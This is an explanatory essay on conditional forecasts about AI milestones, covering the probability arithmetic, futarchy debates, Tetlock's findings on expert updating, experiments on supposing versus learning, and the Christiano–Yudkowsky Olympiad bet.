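# Conditional forecasts about AI milestones and how experts update on them

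## What a conditional forecast says and how it can be checked

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event, assuming that another event happens. Researchers now ask experts for such forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), mostly to learn which new abilities the experts would treat as warning signs. A typical question is how much the risk of an epidemic would rise if AI could match expert virologists. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity answered a version of this question. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, had reached several stated capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

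The study came from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). According to its page *About FRI*, the institute assembles panels of experts and skilled forecasters to make predictions about long-term problems such as AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk. Many of its studies include superforecasters, who are generalists with top accuracy records in forecasting tournaments. The best-known group came out of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency launched in 2011 (*Meet the Elite Team of Superforecasters*, Entrepreneur, 2021).

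The 0.3% is a baseline forecast, the probability a person gives to the outcome without supposing anything. The 1.5% is a conditional forecast, the probability the person gives when supposing that a particular event, the condition, happens. A condition that consists of a stated level of AI capability, usually a test result, is a milestone. The stated update is the difference between the two forecasts, here 1.2 percentage points, and is the change the person says the condition would cause. The realized update is the change the person makes after learning that the condition has happened. Measuring it takes a second survey, such as the one in Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, whose respondents gave risk forecasts before and after they learned the results of a laboratory trial.

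### The arithmetic behind the answers

A person's baseline and conditional forecasts are not independent of each other. The law of total probability ties them together:

P(harm) = P(milestone) × P(harm | milestone) + P(no milestone) × P(harm | no milestone)

The upright bar means "given". Suppose someone puts the baseline risk of some catastrophe at 2%, the chance that AI reaches the milestone at 25%, and the risk of catastrophe if it does at 5%. Out of 10,000 possible futures, the catastrophe then happens in 200. AI reaches the milestone in 2,500, and 5% of those, or 125, include the catastrophe. The other 75 catastrophes must be among the 7,500 futures without the milestone, so the three forecasts imply a 1% risk if AI doesn't reach it.

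The same rule can recover a missing price in a betting market. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) uses three prices from a site where people bet internet points: 6% for the use of a nuclear weapon in combat in 2022, 5% for NATO declaring a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 18% for nuclear use if NATO declared one. Together, these imply a price of about 5.4% for nuclear use without a declaration.

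Often researchers ask only for the baseline and the conditional forecast. That is too little to solve the equation, but it still limits what the person can believe about the milestone. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so the first term alone cannot exceed the baseline. Dividing through gives a ceiling:

P(milestone) ≤ P(harm) / P(harm | milestone)

With a baseline risk of 2% and a conditional risk of 5%, the milestone's probability can be at most 40%. Someone who gives those two answers and puts that probability at 60% likely has incoherent beliefs. Futures with the milestone would alone contribute 3% to the total risk, more than the 2% baseline, so the risk in the remaining futures would have to be negative. A simpler mistake is to give a baseline of 2%, a risk of 5% with the milestone and a risk of 3% without it. The baseline is a weighted average of the two conditional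 risks, so it must lie between them.

An expert can give inconsistent forecasts without being careless. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who first puts an outcome at 10%, then estimates how likely a related event is and how likely the outcome would be with and without it. Together, these later estimates imply a 13% chance of the outcome. Molly's method does not require the expert to reconcile the two figures, on the ground that if thinking about the event changed the expert's mind, the event was informative. This is reasonable for finding good questions, but it makes updates awkward to measure because the first baseline is now out of date. If the expert's forecast given the event is 15%, the stated update is five percentage points from the old baseline and two from the new one, and the three-point difference comes from the expert having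 thought harder.

### Two meanings of "the risk would rise"

In the worked example, the milestone raises the risk to 5%. That is two and a half times the baseline of 2%, and five times the 1% risk in futures without the milestone. A headline could correctly use either ratio. The first shows how much a person would update on hearing that the milestone had happened, while the second compares futures with and without it. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023) gives an example of the second comparison. Users of this forecasting platform put the chance that the value of Google's parent company would fall below $1 trillion at 56% if Microsoft's search engine Bing reached a 5% market share, and at 44% if it did not. The baseline lies somewhere between these two numbers, depending on how likely Bing was to reach that share.

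A short formula connects the two comparisons:

P(harm | milestone) − P(harm) = P(no milestone) × [P(harm | milestone) − P(harm | no milestone)]

In the example, the 3-point rise from the baseline is 75% of the 4-point rise from the figure for no milestone. When the condition is unlikely, the two rises are nearly equal, as with the no-fly zone, where 18% was 3 times the baseline and 3.3 times the figure for no declaration. When the condition is likely, the rise from the baseline is much smaller. If the chance of the milestone goes from 25% to 90% while the 5% and the 1% stay the same, the baseline becomes 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1% = 4.6%, and the rise from it shrinks to 0.4 points, even though the person's view of how dangerous the milestone is has not changed. Failure to reach the milestone would now change the forecast more, cutting the risk from 4.6% to 1%.

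A small stated update can come from someone who thinks the milestone hardly matters, or from someone who thinks it matters a great deal but already expects it. To tell these people apart, a survey has to ask how likely they think the milestone is. The size of the update also depends on the date of the baseline. Suppose someone puts the outcome at 2% today, becomes steadily surer over two years that the milestone is coming, and is at 4.6% the day before it arrives. If their forecast rises to 5% when it does, the update is 0.4 points measured from the day before and 3 points measured from the original survey.

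The same relation can also be used in reverse, to infer conditional forecasts from price movements. Marginal Revolution's *From Prediction Markets to Decision Markets and Beyond!* (2026) uses the example of Graham Platner, a Democratic candidate in Maine. After a scandal, the market probability that Platner would drop out rose from 9% to 96% in a day, while the probability that the Democrats would win the election rose from 54% to 63%. Dividing the 9-point rise by 0.87, the rise in the probability of dropping out, implies that the Democrats' chance of winning was about 10 points higher if Platner dropped out than if Platner stayed in. This calculation assumes that the scandal affected the Democrats' chances only by making Platner's exit more likely. The estimate would be wrong if the scandal also hurt the whole party.

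### Why group medians can break the rules

Published results are usually medians, and medians need not obey the law of total probability even when every member of the group does. Here are three invented forecasters, each of them coherent:

| | Chance of milestone | Risk if reached | Risk if not reached | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Ben | 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Chloe | 50% | 6% | 2% | 4% |
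| Median | 50% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

One person could not consistently hold all the beliefs in the bottom row. A baseline of 2% and a conditional risk of 6% allow the milestone a chance of at most 33%, but the median is 50%. The medians come from different people. The 50% and the 6% are Chloe's answers, while the 2% is Ana's and Ben's baseline, and Chloe's is 4%. The median member expects the milestone to multiply the risk by 1.5, since Ana's forecast would not change, Ben's would be multiplied by 5.5 and Chloe's by 1.5. Someone comparing only the group's medians might instead report that the milestone would triple the risk, from 2% to 6%.

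Averages have a similar problem, because the average of several products does not generally equal the product of the averages. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), an FRI study, warns in a footnote that the average size of a group's updates sometimes suggests a quite different conclusion from a measure calculated for each person and then averaged. A broken ceiling in a table of medians is therefore not evidence that anyone in the group reasoned badly, which only the individual answers can show. Similarly, the epidemic figures of 0.3% and 1.5% are the medians of two sets of answers, so they do not show that the typical expert expected a fivefold rise.

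### Evidence or cause

A coherent person can interpret a conditional question in two ways. On the evidential reading, the person treats the condition as evidence and asks what the world must be like if it happened. On the causal reading, the condition is a change made while all else stays equal. Statisticians write the first as P(A | B) and the second as P(A | do(B)), where B is the condition and A is the outcome. Philh (2024), in *Conditional prediction markets are evidential, not causal*, contrasts worlds where a thing happens with worlds where "I make thing happen".

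An AI milestone can be strong evidence of a risk without causing it. Suppose that a general surge in AI ability makes an epidemic more likely, and that a virology test only measures that surge. News that a model had passed the test would then justify raising the forecast from 2% to 5%, but a company that trained its model to fail the test would not reduce the danger.

The sharpest debate over the two readings concerns conditional prediction markets. In an ordinary prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 40 cents suggests a probability of 40%. A conditional market works the same way, except that everyone gets their money back if the condition fails. Traders can therefore ignore how likely the condition is and think only about what would follow. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such prices to choose between policies, a system called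 futarchy. For example, a company would fire its chief executive if traders expected a higher share price with the executive fired than with the executive kept.

Dynomight, a pseudonymous blogger, objects that conditional prediction market prices are only conditional probabilities, which don't show whether the condition causes the outcome. Emissions might be more likely to rise in futures with a climate treaty because rising emissions lead worried voters to demand one. A no-fly zone might be associated with nuclear war partly because only aggressive leaders would declare one, and they would do other dangerous things too. Specifying the order of events helps in the treaty example but not in the no-fly zone example, because the leaders' aggression affects both the declaration and what follows. Dynomight compares such prices to observational statistics, such as the finding that people with high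 vitamin D levels die at about 56% of the rate of people with low levels. People with high levels are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke.

*Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, a 2025 sequel by Dynomight, argues that letting the market make the decision does not help, and proposes a test with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. When trading ends, the organizer flips whichever coin has the higher price and cancels the other market. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for coin B. If others discover that B always lands heads, its price rises, B is flipped and the contract pays $1. If they discover that it always lands tails, its price collapses and the trader gets a refund.

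Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction site Manifold, ran the test, and coin B's secret was due to be revealed 24 hours before the market closed. Traders soon pushed coin B to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. The article says Dynomight predicted this correctly but calls the set-up artificial, because real decisions rarely involve exactly known odds and a scheduled revelation just before the choice.

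In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that the prices were badly biased and blames the order of events. Traders set a price, then information came out, then the decision followed from that information. The bias should go away if people with inside information can trade and the decision comes at an announced time right after the prices form. If the timing is uncertain, Hanson would run a new market at each possible date, with waiting as one option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that the market would have passed, and maintains that serious distortions are rare.

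*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes that last claim with the example of a huge, useless bronze bull. If traders believe that the market approves such extravagance only in good times, they associate approval with prosperity and bid up the contract conditional on it, so the bull gets built at a loss. This can happen without any secret information from outside the market. The field evidence is thin, by the article's own account. In a prediction market inside Ford, traders overpriced weak car features in contracts that were conditional on the company testing them with customers. The traders may have taken a decision to test as a sign of merit, but the result is hard to interpret because some of the features never reached customers.

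Both camps agree that making decisions at random can in principle turn a conditional price into a causal one. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have an EDT Flaw* proposes cancelling 99.9% of markets, which leaves decision-makers free to use the prices, and settling the rest after a random decision. The camps disagree about cost and manipulation, because someone who gains from a decision could push its price while risking money only in the rare market that isn't cancelled.

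The scheme for firing executives can't be applied to AI milestones, because nobody can decide by lot whether AI will match expert virologists. Dynomight's original point therefore applies in full to surveys about milestones, and it is safest to read their answers as evidential unless the wording tells respondents to hold everything else fixed. Evidential answers suit someone looking for warning signs, who wants to know what a test result would reveal, including whatever else is probably true if it comes in. A government deciding whether to block a capability needs the causal answer. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the guide to a commercial forecasting tool, directs users to a separate function when the condition is something they control.

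### What can be scored

An ordinary forecast can be scored once the event happens or fails to happen. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition also comes true. Metaculus scores only the branch that matches what happened, so if Bing misses its 5% share, the 44% forecast counts and the 56% forecast is void. If someone gives a milestone a 25% chance, then by their own estimate there is a 75% chance that the forecast of most interest, the one conditional on the milestone, will never be scored.

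Even when the condition comes true, a single outcome is weak evidence of how accurate a forecast of a small risk was. If AI reaches the milestone and no catastrophe follows, a forecast of 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0025 and a forecast of 1% gets 0.0001, both close to the perfect score of 0. Telling a good forecaster of rare events from a bad one takes many comparable questions, and there is no such set of questions for AI catastrophes.

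Forecasts about distant outcomes cannot be scored yet. *Conditional Trees* (2024), FRI's question series on the forecasting site Metaculus, includes a question on whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, which closes in July 2100.

Some checks are possible sooner. Because a milestone has a date, researchers can score the forecast of the milestone itself within a few years. They can check coherence immediately if respondents give all four numbers in the law of total probability. After a milestone arrives, they can also compare how respondents actually updated with how they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues, who asked AI experts and superforecasters which events would change their forecasts, suggest making this comparison as the study's questions begin to resolve in 2030.

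A match in that comparison shows that a forecaster is consistent, but not that the forecast is accurate. Suppose two forecasters both start at 2%, and one says the milestone would move them to 5% while the other says it would change nothing. If the milestone arrives and each updates as predicted, both are consistent, yet their forecasts now differ by a factor of two and a half, and their updates don't show who is closer to the truth.

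A mismatch is also hard to interpret. People learn other things between the two surveys, and a new safeguard may lower the risk while the milestone raises it. The milestone also comes with details that the question left open, such as whether one company reached it or ten. Or the person may have been wrong about what would change their mind. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested this possibility on political experts well before anyone surveyed forecasters about AI.

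## Political experts who said in advance what would change their minds

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports a study of how well political experts forecast and how they respond to their mistakes. The experts made what Tetlock called reputational bets. For example, an expert who believes a government is stable estimates how likely it is to collapse if that belief is right, and how likely if a rival belief is right. If the two estimates differ, the expert has a stake in the result. Once the outcome was clear, Tetlock asked the experts again how much they trusted their own view, and compared their answers with the level of trust their earlier estimates implied.

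### How a bet becomes a prescribed update

The required answer comes from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. With two competing views, it is easiest to write in odds:

new odds on own view = old odds × P(outcome | own view) / P(outcome | rival view)

A hypothetical expert might be 80% confident that a government is stable and 20% confident that it is fragile. The expert puts the chance of collapse within five years at 20% if the government is stable and 60% if it is fragile. Out of 1,000 possible worlds, the government is stable in 800 and collapses in 160 of those. It is fragile in the other 200 and collapses in 120 of those. The government was therefore stable in 160 of the 280 worlds where it collapses. If it does collapse, the expert's confidence that it was stable should fall from 80% to 57%, a prescribed update of 23 percentage points.

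If the government survives, the same arithmetic raises the expert's confidence to 89%. Winning raises confidence less than losing lowers it because the expert expected to win. Weighted by their chances of 72% and 28%, the two results average out to the 80% the expert started with, so a coherent person can never expect a bet to make them more confident.

Tetlock divided the experts into hedgehogs and foxes, names from a line of ancient Greek poetry that the philosopher Isaiah Berlin had made famous. Hedgehogs know one big thing and apply it everywhere, while foxes know many things. According to Cato Unbound, foxes drew on a wide range of sources and tools and often used words like "however" in their explanations, while hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover".

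*Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the book, reports that when a result surprised them, foxes moved about 59% of the prescribed amount and hedgehogs about 19%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs moved in the wrong direction, becoming more confident in the view that had just failed. At these rates, a fox in the invented expert's position would end up at about 67% after the collapse and a hedgehog at about 76%, when both should be at 57%.

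Updating too little after a loss matters more if experts also update fully after a win. Suppose the invented expert starts at 80% and goes up to 89% after a win, but makes only the hedgehog's 19% of the required move after a loss. On average, the expert will then end up at about 85%. The extra five points come from this uneven updating and would grow with every new bet.

The shortfall could mean that the experts refused to follow their own numbers or that the numbers were wrong from the start, and the percentages alone can't show which. Experts who are keen on a theory may exaggerate how sharply its predictions differ from a rival's. If the invented expert decides on reflection that the chances of collapse were 30% and 45%, a correct update takes confidence from 80% to 73%. That is about a third of the update that the original answers implied, even though the expert responded correctly to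 the collapse and erred only in those answers.

Forecasts about AI have the same ambiguity. An expert who says that a milestone would triple the risk of an epidemic, but barely changes their forecast after the milestone is reached, may be stubborn or may have given a careless conditional forecast. Either way, anyone who used the original answer to decide what to watch for was watching for something that turned out not to be a warning sign.

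### What the losers said

Experts whose predictions failed usually had reasons for not changing their minds as they had said they would. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm that summarized the book, lists three: the prediction was wrong only about timing, it almost came true, or the expert had bad luck. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game*, Tetlock gave another, that the forecast was the right mistake to make. Someone who had wrongly predicted that a country had weapons of mass destruction could say that overestimating them was better than underestimating them. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) adds an excuse that vague wording allows. A prediction that something might happen "all else equal" is nearly impossible to refute, because all else is never equal outside a laboratory and "might" can mean 10% or 90%.

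These excuses are sometimes valid, since governments do survive by luck and some fall a year after the deadline. But a forecast with a probability attached already accounts for such cases. When the invented expert gave a 20% chance of collapse even if the government was stable, that 20% included bad luck, freak events and every other way the expert could be right about stability and still see a collapse. An expert who then cites bad luck as a reason not to update is counting it twice.

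Bad luck is still a fair explanation for a single wrong forecast, but a run of forecasts can test it. Someone who is right to be 80% sure should lose about one bet in five. If the bets are independent, the chance of losing five or more out of ten is only about 3%, so luck is a poor explanation for such a record.

An expert whose prediction missed its deadline can reasonably blame the timing if the theory is definite about what will happen but vague about when. But the expert should have said so in advance by giving the theory a lower probability of producing the event before the deadline. Missing the deadline would then have called for a smaller update. A forecaster who gave an AI milestone a 90% chance by 2030 and sees it arrive in 2032 was right that it would happen but wrong about when, and the timing may have been what mattered if the forecast was meant to guide preparation.

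A near miss can be evidence because it provides more information than the outcome alone. Suppose the expert predicted that a government would collapse, but it survived only because a coup failed by a few hours. If this was much more likely under the expert's view than under the rival's, it supports the expert's view even though the government didn't collapse. But the expert would also have to count close calls against their view when their predictions come true. Otherwise, they will drift toward certainty whatever happens.

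The right-mistake defense can justify an action, since taking precautions against a weapon that turns out not to exist may do less harm than ignoring one that does. But it gives no reason to keep believing in the weapon. An official who paid for protection against an AI-enabled epidemic might reasonably defend the spending after a reassuring test result, but should still lower their estimate of the risk.

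In forecasts about AI, the most common legitimate excuse will probably be that the condition wasn't quite met. A company may announce that its model beat a team of virologists, while critics object that the model had already seen the questions. If the condition wasn't met, the conditional forecast doesn't apply. More often, it's uncertain whether the condition was met. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for such cases is to apply the law of total probability again, using how likely the condition now seems. The person from the previous section, who started at 2%, should move to 3.8% on becoming 70% sure that AI has reached the milestone. Doubt about the test justifies a smaller update, but it justifies staying at 2% only if the doubt is as great as it was before the announcement.

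Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs typically belong to political or theoretical movements, whose members back them up and help them explain away unexpected evidence. Debates about AI risk have such camps too, so respondents recruited mainly from one camp may show smaller realized updates than unattached generalists would. This is a guess based on Tetlock's results, but anyone who runs a survey twice could check it by recording each respondent's camp.

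Experts can also update less than they said they would because they misremember their earlier forecasts. According to Collins, when Tetlock asked experts to recall their forecasts in *Expert Political Judgment*, many claimed to have given what actually happened a higher probability than they had. Foxes were less prone to this. Misremembering in this way makes the outcome seem less surprising, so a smaller update seems warranted. If the invented expert recalls giving a 40% chance of collapse under the stable view instead of 20%, their confidence in that view should fall only from 80% to 73%, and they can feel that they have honestly updated as much as they promised. A survey that asks people after a milestone how much it changed their minds would include these errors in its data, so researchers need a record of the original answers.

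### Supposing something and learning it

Tetlock's experts had years of reputation at stake, but even people with nothing at stake may be unable to say how they would respond to news, because imagining a fact is different from knowing it. Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested this in three experiments on Princeton undergraduates. According to Bayes' rule, a person should give an event the same probability when supposing a fact as after learning it, as long as they learn nothing else relevant. The researchers had some students learn facts and others suppose the same facts, then compared their answers.

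In the first experiment, 40 students looked through decks of 20 cards. Each card had a dog or a duck on one half and a green or yellow square on the other. The students saw each card for about half a second, too briefly to keep count. They shuffled the deck and drew a card face down. In the learning group, the experimenter uncovered one half of the card, for example a green square, and asked how likely it was that the hidden half showed a dog. In the supposing group, nobody saw either half, and the experimenter asked how likely a dog was, supposing that the square was green. Each student in the supposing group answered the same questions as a partner in the learning group.

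The average answers were almost identical, at 50% for learners and 49% for supposers. But the learners were more accurate, missing the true proportions in the deck by an average of 9 percentage points, compared with 16 for the supposers. The learner did better in 16 of the 20 pairs. The second experiment repeated the first with 40 new students and more lopsided decks. In one deck, 9 of the 11 green cards showed dogs and 8 of the 9 yellow cards showed ducks. The averages were again close, at 50% for learners and 48% for supposers, but learners missed by 13 points and supposers by 21.

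The two card experiments show that supposing adds error, even in a task where all the relevant information was available moments earlier. They don't show that supposing leads to smaller updates. In the first experiment, the supposers' answers were on average 19 points away from 50%, compared with 14 for the learners. In the second, the learners' answers were further from 50%, by 23 points to 18. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this reversal follows from the learners' accuracy, since the true proportions were closer to 50% in the first set of decks than in the second.

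The third experiment is closer to a real forecast, and in it the learning and supposing groups differed in a consistent direction. Sixty students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won or lost particular swing states in the 1992 presidential election. Students in the learning group watched the experimenter look up the result for one state on a website, then judged a second state. Students in the supposing group judged the second state after being asked to suppose the same result in the first. A third group of 20 judged the second state with no information about the first, as a baseline. Students who had learned of or supposed a win in the first state estimated the chance of a win in the second, and those who had learned of or supposed a loss estimated the chance of a loss.

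| Group | Average probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no first state | 51% | 0.29 |
| Supposed the first result | 53% | 0.25 |
| Learned the first result | 64% | 0.18 |

When people only supposed a result was true, their average forecast was 2 points from the baseline, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. When people learned the result, the average was 13 points from the baseline. Those who learned the result were also more accurate than those who supposed it in 17 of the 20 pairs. Those who supposed it did no better than a Brier score of 0.25, which anyone would get by answering 50% every time.

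The learners don't seem to have overreacted much. Clinton had the same result in both states in 60% of the pairs, so the ideal average forecast would have been near 60%. The learners' 64% was a little too high, and the supposers' 53% was too low. The learners were also better at distinguishing pairs with the same result from pairs with different results. They gave an average of 72% when the two states had gone the same way and 50% when they hadn't, while the supposers gave 55% and 48%.

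Zhao and colleagues think the people asked to suppose a result may have failed to imagine what it would be like to believe it. For example, they doubt that anyone could say in advance how probable other things would seem if lions were found roaming the neighborhood. The AI case is fairly similar. Someone asked in 2020 to suppose that a chatbot would soon outperform virologists had to imagine a world that differed from theirs in many ways, and might easily have answered as if only the test score had changed.

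The experiments are small, and all the participants were students at one university. No student first supposed a result and then learned it, so the study measures a difference between groups and can't show how far a person's actual update would differ from the one they stated. But the paired students answered identical questions, which rules out the simplest objection, that those who learned the results had easier questions.

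### Why the two gaps point in opposite directions

Tetlock's experts changed their views less after learning the outcome than their earlier answers implied they would. In the third experiment, students who learned a result changed their views more than others who only supposed it. The updates AI forecasters state in advance will therefore be larger than their actual updates if they behave like the experts, and smaller if they behave like the students.

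The difference is partly due to what the participants had to estimate. The students imagined one fact and gave the conditional probability directly. Tetlock's experts gave only the inputs to Bayes' rule, and Tetlock used them to calculate how confident the experts should be afterward. They might have predicted a much smaller change if he had asked them outright. An expert who foresaw their own stubbornness would then have shown no gap between the predicted change and the actual one. Surveys about AI resemble the students' task in this respect, because they usually ask for the risk given the milestone.

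The students also had less at stake than Tetlock's experts. Their careers did not depend on whether Clinton had carried Ohio, and they had no theory to protect if they were wrong about one state. Someone who has argued for years that language models are harmless, or that they are about to cause a disaster, is in the same position as Tetlock's experts. The students also answered within minutes, while a political forecast can take years to resolve, which leaves time for other news and for forecasters to remember their predictions as better than they were.

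Both effects can act on the same person. Suppose an expert puts the risk of an epidemic at 1% and predicts that a milestone would raise that estimate to 2%. With an open mind, the expert would move to 4% on learning that the milestone had been reached. If defensiveness cuts that move to a third, the forecast ends up at 2%, exactly as predicted. This would look like self-knowledge, but only because two errors cancelled out. To separate the effects, researchers could ask people with and without a public position on the subject how they would respond to a piece of news, then give both groups that news.

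### Strong evidence, weak evidence and small steps

How far people fall short of the correct update also depends on the strength of the evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, measured this in experiments where the correct response was known. In the simplest version of such a task, two possibilities are equally likely, and a signal points to the true one with a stated probability, called its strength. After a signal with a strength of 75%, a person should be 75% sure of what it indicates. Participants inferred too much from signals weaker than about 64% and too little from stronger ones.

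They summarize the pattern with two numbers, 0.88 and 0.76, which fit a simple curve:

inferred log-odds = 0.88 × (correct log-odds)^0.76

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, and are zero when the two possibilities are equally likely. Because the exponent is less than one, the curve exaggerates small values and compresses large ones. It gives these responses:

| Correct probability after the signal | Probability people give, from the curve |
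|---|---|
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 99% | 94% |

The errors look small in the middle of the table but matter at the end, where someone who is 94% sure allows a 6% chance of being wrong when the evidence justifies only 1%.

The curve also gives a rough way to judge whether Tetlock's experts were just bad at probability. In the government example, collapse was three times as likely under the fragile view as under the stable one, which corresponds to a signal strength of 75%. A person who followed the curve would drop from 80% to about 61%, roughly 84% of the prescribed update. Foxes made 59% of the prescribed update and hedgehogs 19%. The outcomes of the experts' real forecasts may have been stronger evidence than the collapse in this example, in which case the curve would predict a larger shortfall. But a figure as low as 19% is hard to explain without the excuses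 and faulty memories that Tetlock recorded.

People who scored lower on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures the habit of checking a tempting first answer, made larger errors of both kinds. Participants could also buy signals, and they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. Experts deciding which AI test results would be most valuable could make the same mistake, favoring many minor benchmark scores over one expensive trial.

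Real forecasters are seldom told how strong a piece of evidence is. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) analyzes more than 400,000 predictions from a four-year forecasting tournament. It separately measures how often people revised their forecasts, how large the revisions were, and how inclined people were to confirm an earlier forecast instead of changing it. The most accurate forecasters revised often and in small steps. In a Scientific American article, the researchers describe giving about half of the participants, chosen at random, an hour of training in prediction. The trained group made smaller, more frequent updates and forecast more accurately. The random assignment shows that the training helped, but some of the benefit may have come from changes other than better updating, such as more accurate first forecasts.

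Updating in small steps works well when news arrives gradually. A forecaster who does this may have made most of the update before a milestone arrives, so surveys on the day before and the day after could make a fox look like a hedgehog. Regular forecasts over the whole period would distinguish them, because the fox's forecasts would have been rising for months. Small steps are less useful when a single result comes all at once, as it did for the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey about a laboratory trial. If the result is surprising and the trial is good, one large update may be more accurate.

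## Mathematics milestones that arrived early

### An Olympiad gold medal by 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which high school students attempt six hard problems over two days. In early 2022, the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly disagreed about how soon an AI could win a gold medal. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would win gold at least once from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those contests.

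Christiano also wrote down what losing would change. A gold medal would raise Christiano's probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, where transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The probability of a hard takeoff, a very fast jump to overwhelmingly powerful AI, would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%. Christiano would also take the medal as a sign of general overconfidence about the future. A bronze or silver medal would not prompt any of these updates.

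The post gives no such figures for Yudkowsky. Christiano thought a gold medal would lend some support to Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict. Yudkowsky commented that they settled on the Olympiad only after he had named several other events that looked more likely under Christiano's view of the world, such as a four-year doubling of the economy before AI ends the world.

By the law of total probability, Christiano's 25% baseline for transformative AI by 2040, 8% chance of gold and 40% forecast given gold imply a forecast of 23.7% without gold. Four years without gold would have lowered Christiano's estimate by little more than a percentage point. The same numbers imply that gold had about a 13% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and about a 6% chance if it wasn't. Christiano was therefore treating the medal as fairly modest evidence for transformative AI, with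 a likelihood ratio of about two to one.

Forecasters should have made part of the update before any AI won gold. In July 2024, an AI system reached the silver-medal standard. Silver did not count as the milestone, but it made gold the following year much more likely. If someone with Christiano's numbers had then raised the chance of gold to 70%, their probability of transformative AI by 2040 should already have been 35%, and the gold medal itself should have added only five percentage points, bringing it to 40%.

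Christiano and Yudkowsky also discussed how much credit the winner should get. Christiano measured credit in bits, with one bit for giving the outcome twice the probability the other person did. Yudkowsky would get one bit if an AI won gold, since he gave that 16% and Christiano gave it 8%. Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit if no AI won, since he gave that 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. Christiano first suggested that observers who had trusted the two equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. A commenter called this far too strong, given how little effort either had put into the question, and proposed increasing Yudkowsky's weight by about 5%. Christiano basically agreed and moved his suggestion to a footnote. He had never worked on theorem proving, and described the bet as mostly a test of one intuition about it.

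Another commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, argued that winning gold would be much easier for a machine than solving the hardest problem. Standard algebra software could probably handle most geometry problems, which are typically worth 14 of the 42 points. On the 2015 problems, a program assembled from specialized solvers might have scored 35 points and still been far from able to solve the hardest one. A medal won that way would still settle the bet, though it would be weak evidence of general reasoning.

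### The result and the bet's loose ends

AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. Yudkowsky and Christiano had never fully agreed on the details that determined whether this satisfied their bet. They had borrowed the rules of an existing challenge, which required the developer to release the AI publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky objected to that requirement at the outset and stood by his 16% probability that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. On the page for *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about the bet, Christiano wrote that the largest confusion was whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. He also worried about long delays between the contest and an AI's answers, since a developer might adjust the system after seeing the problems.

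The market eventually resolved to yes, and a commenter on Christiano's post reported that Christiano had confirmed it. This settles who won, but doesn't show whether Christiano's forecasts moved to 40% and 50%, or had already moved before the medal. Gold came only in the last of the four years, and Christiano had also planned a somewhat smaller update if AI won gold in only some of those years and couldn't solve the hardest problems. Yudkowsky had not stated an update to check. Another commenter reported losing track of which views about AI had produced the disagreement.

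Forecasters in a much larger study did worse than Yudkowsky. FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran for four months in 2022 and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. The participants could revise their answers until the end of October, a month before the release of ChatGPT. Their forecasts for the Olympiad and three standard tests of language models appear in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

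| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |

On average, the superforecasters gave these four outcomes a probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did so less. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But they are far from independent, because the same improvement in language models drove all four. A forecaster who misjudged that trend would miss all of them, so the results are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

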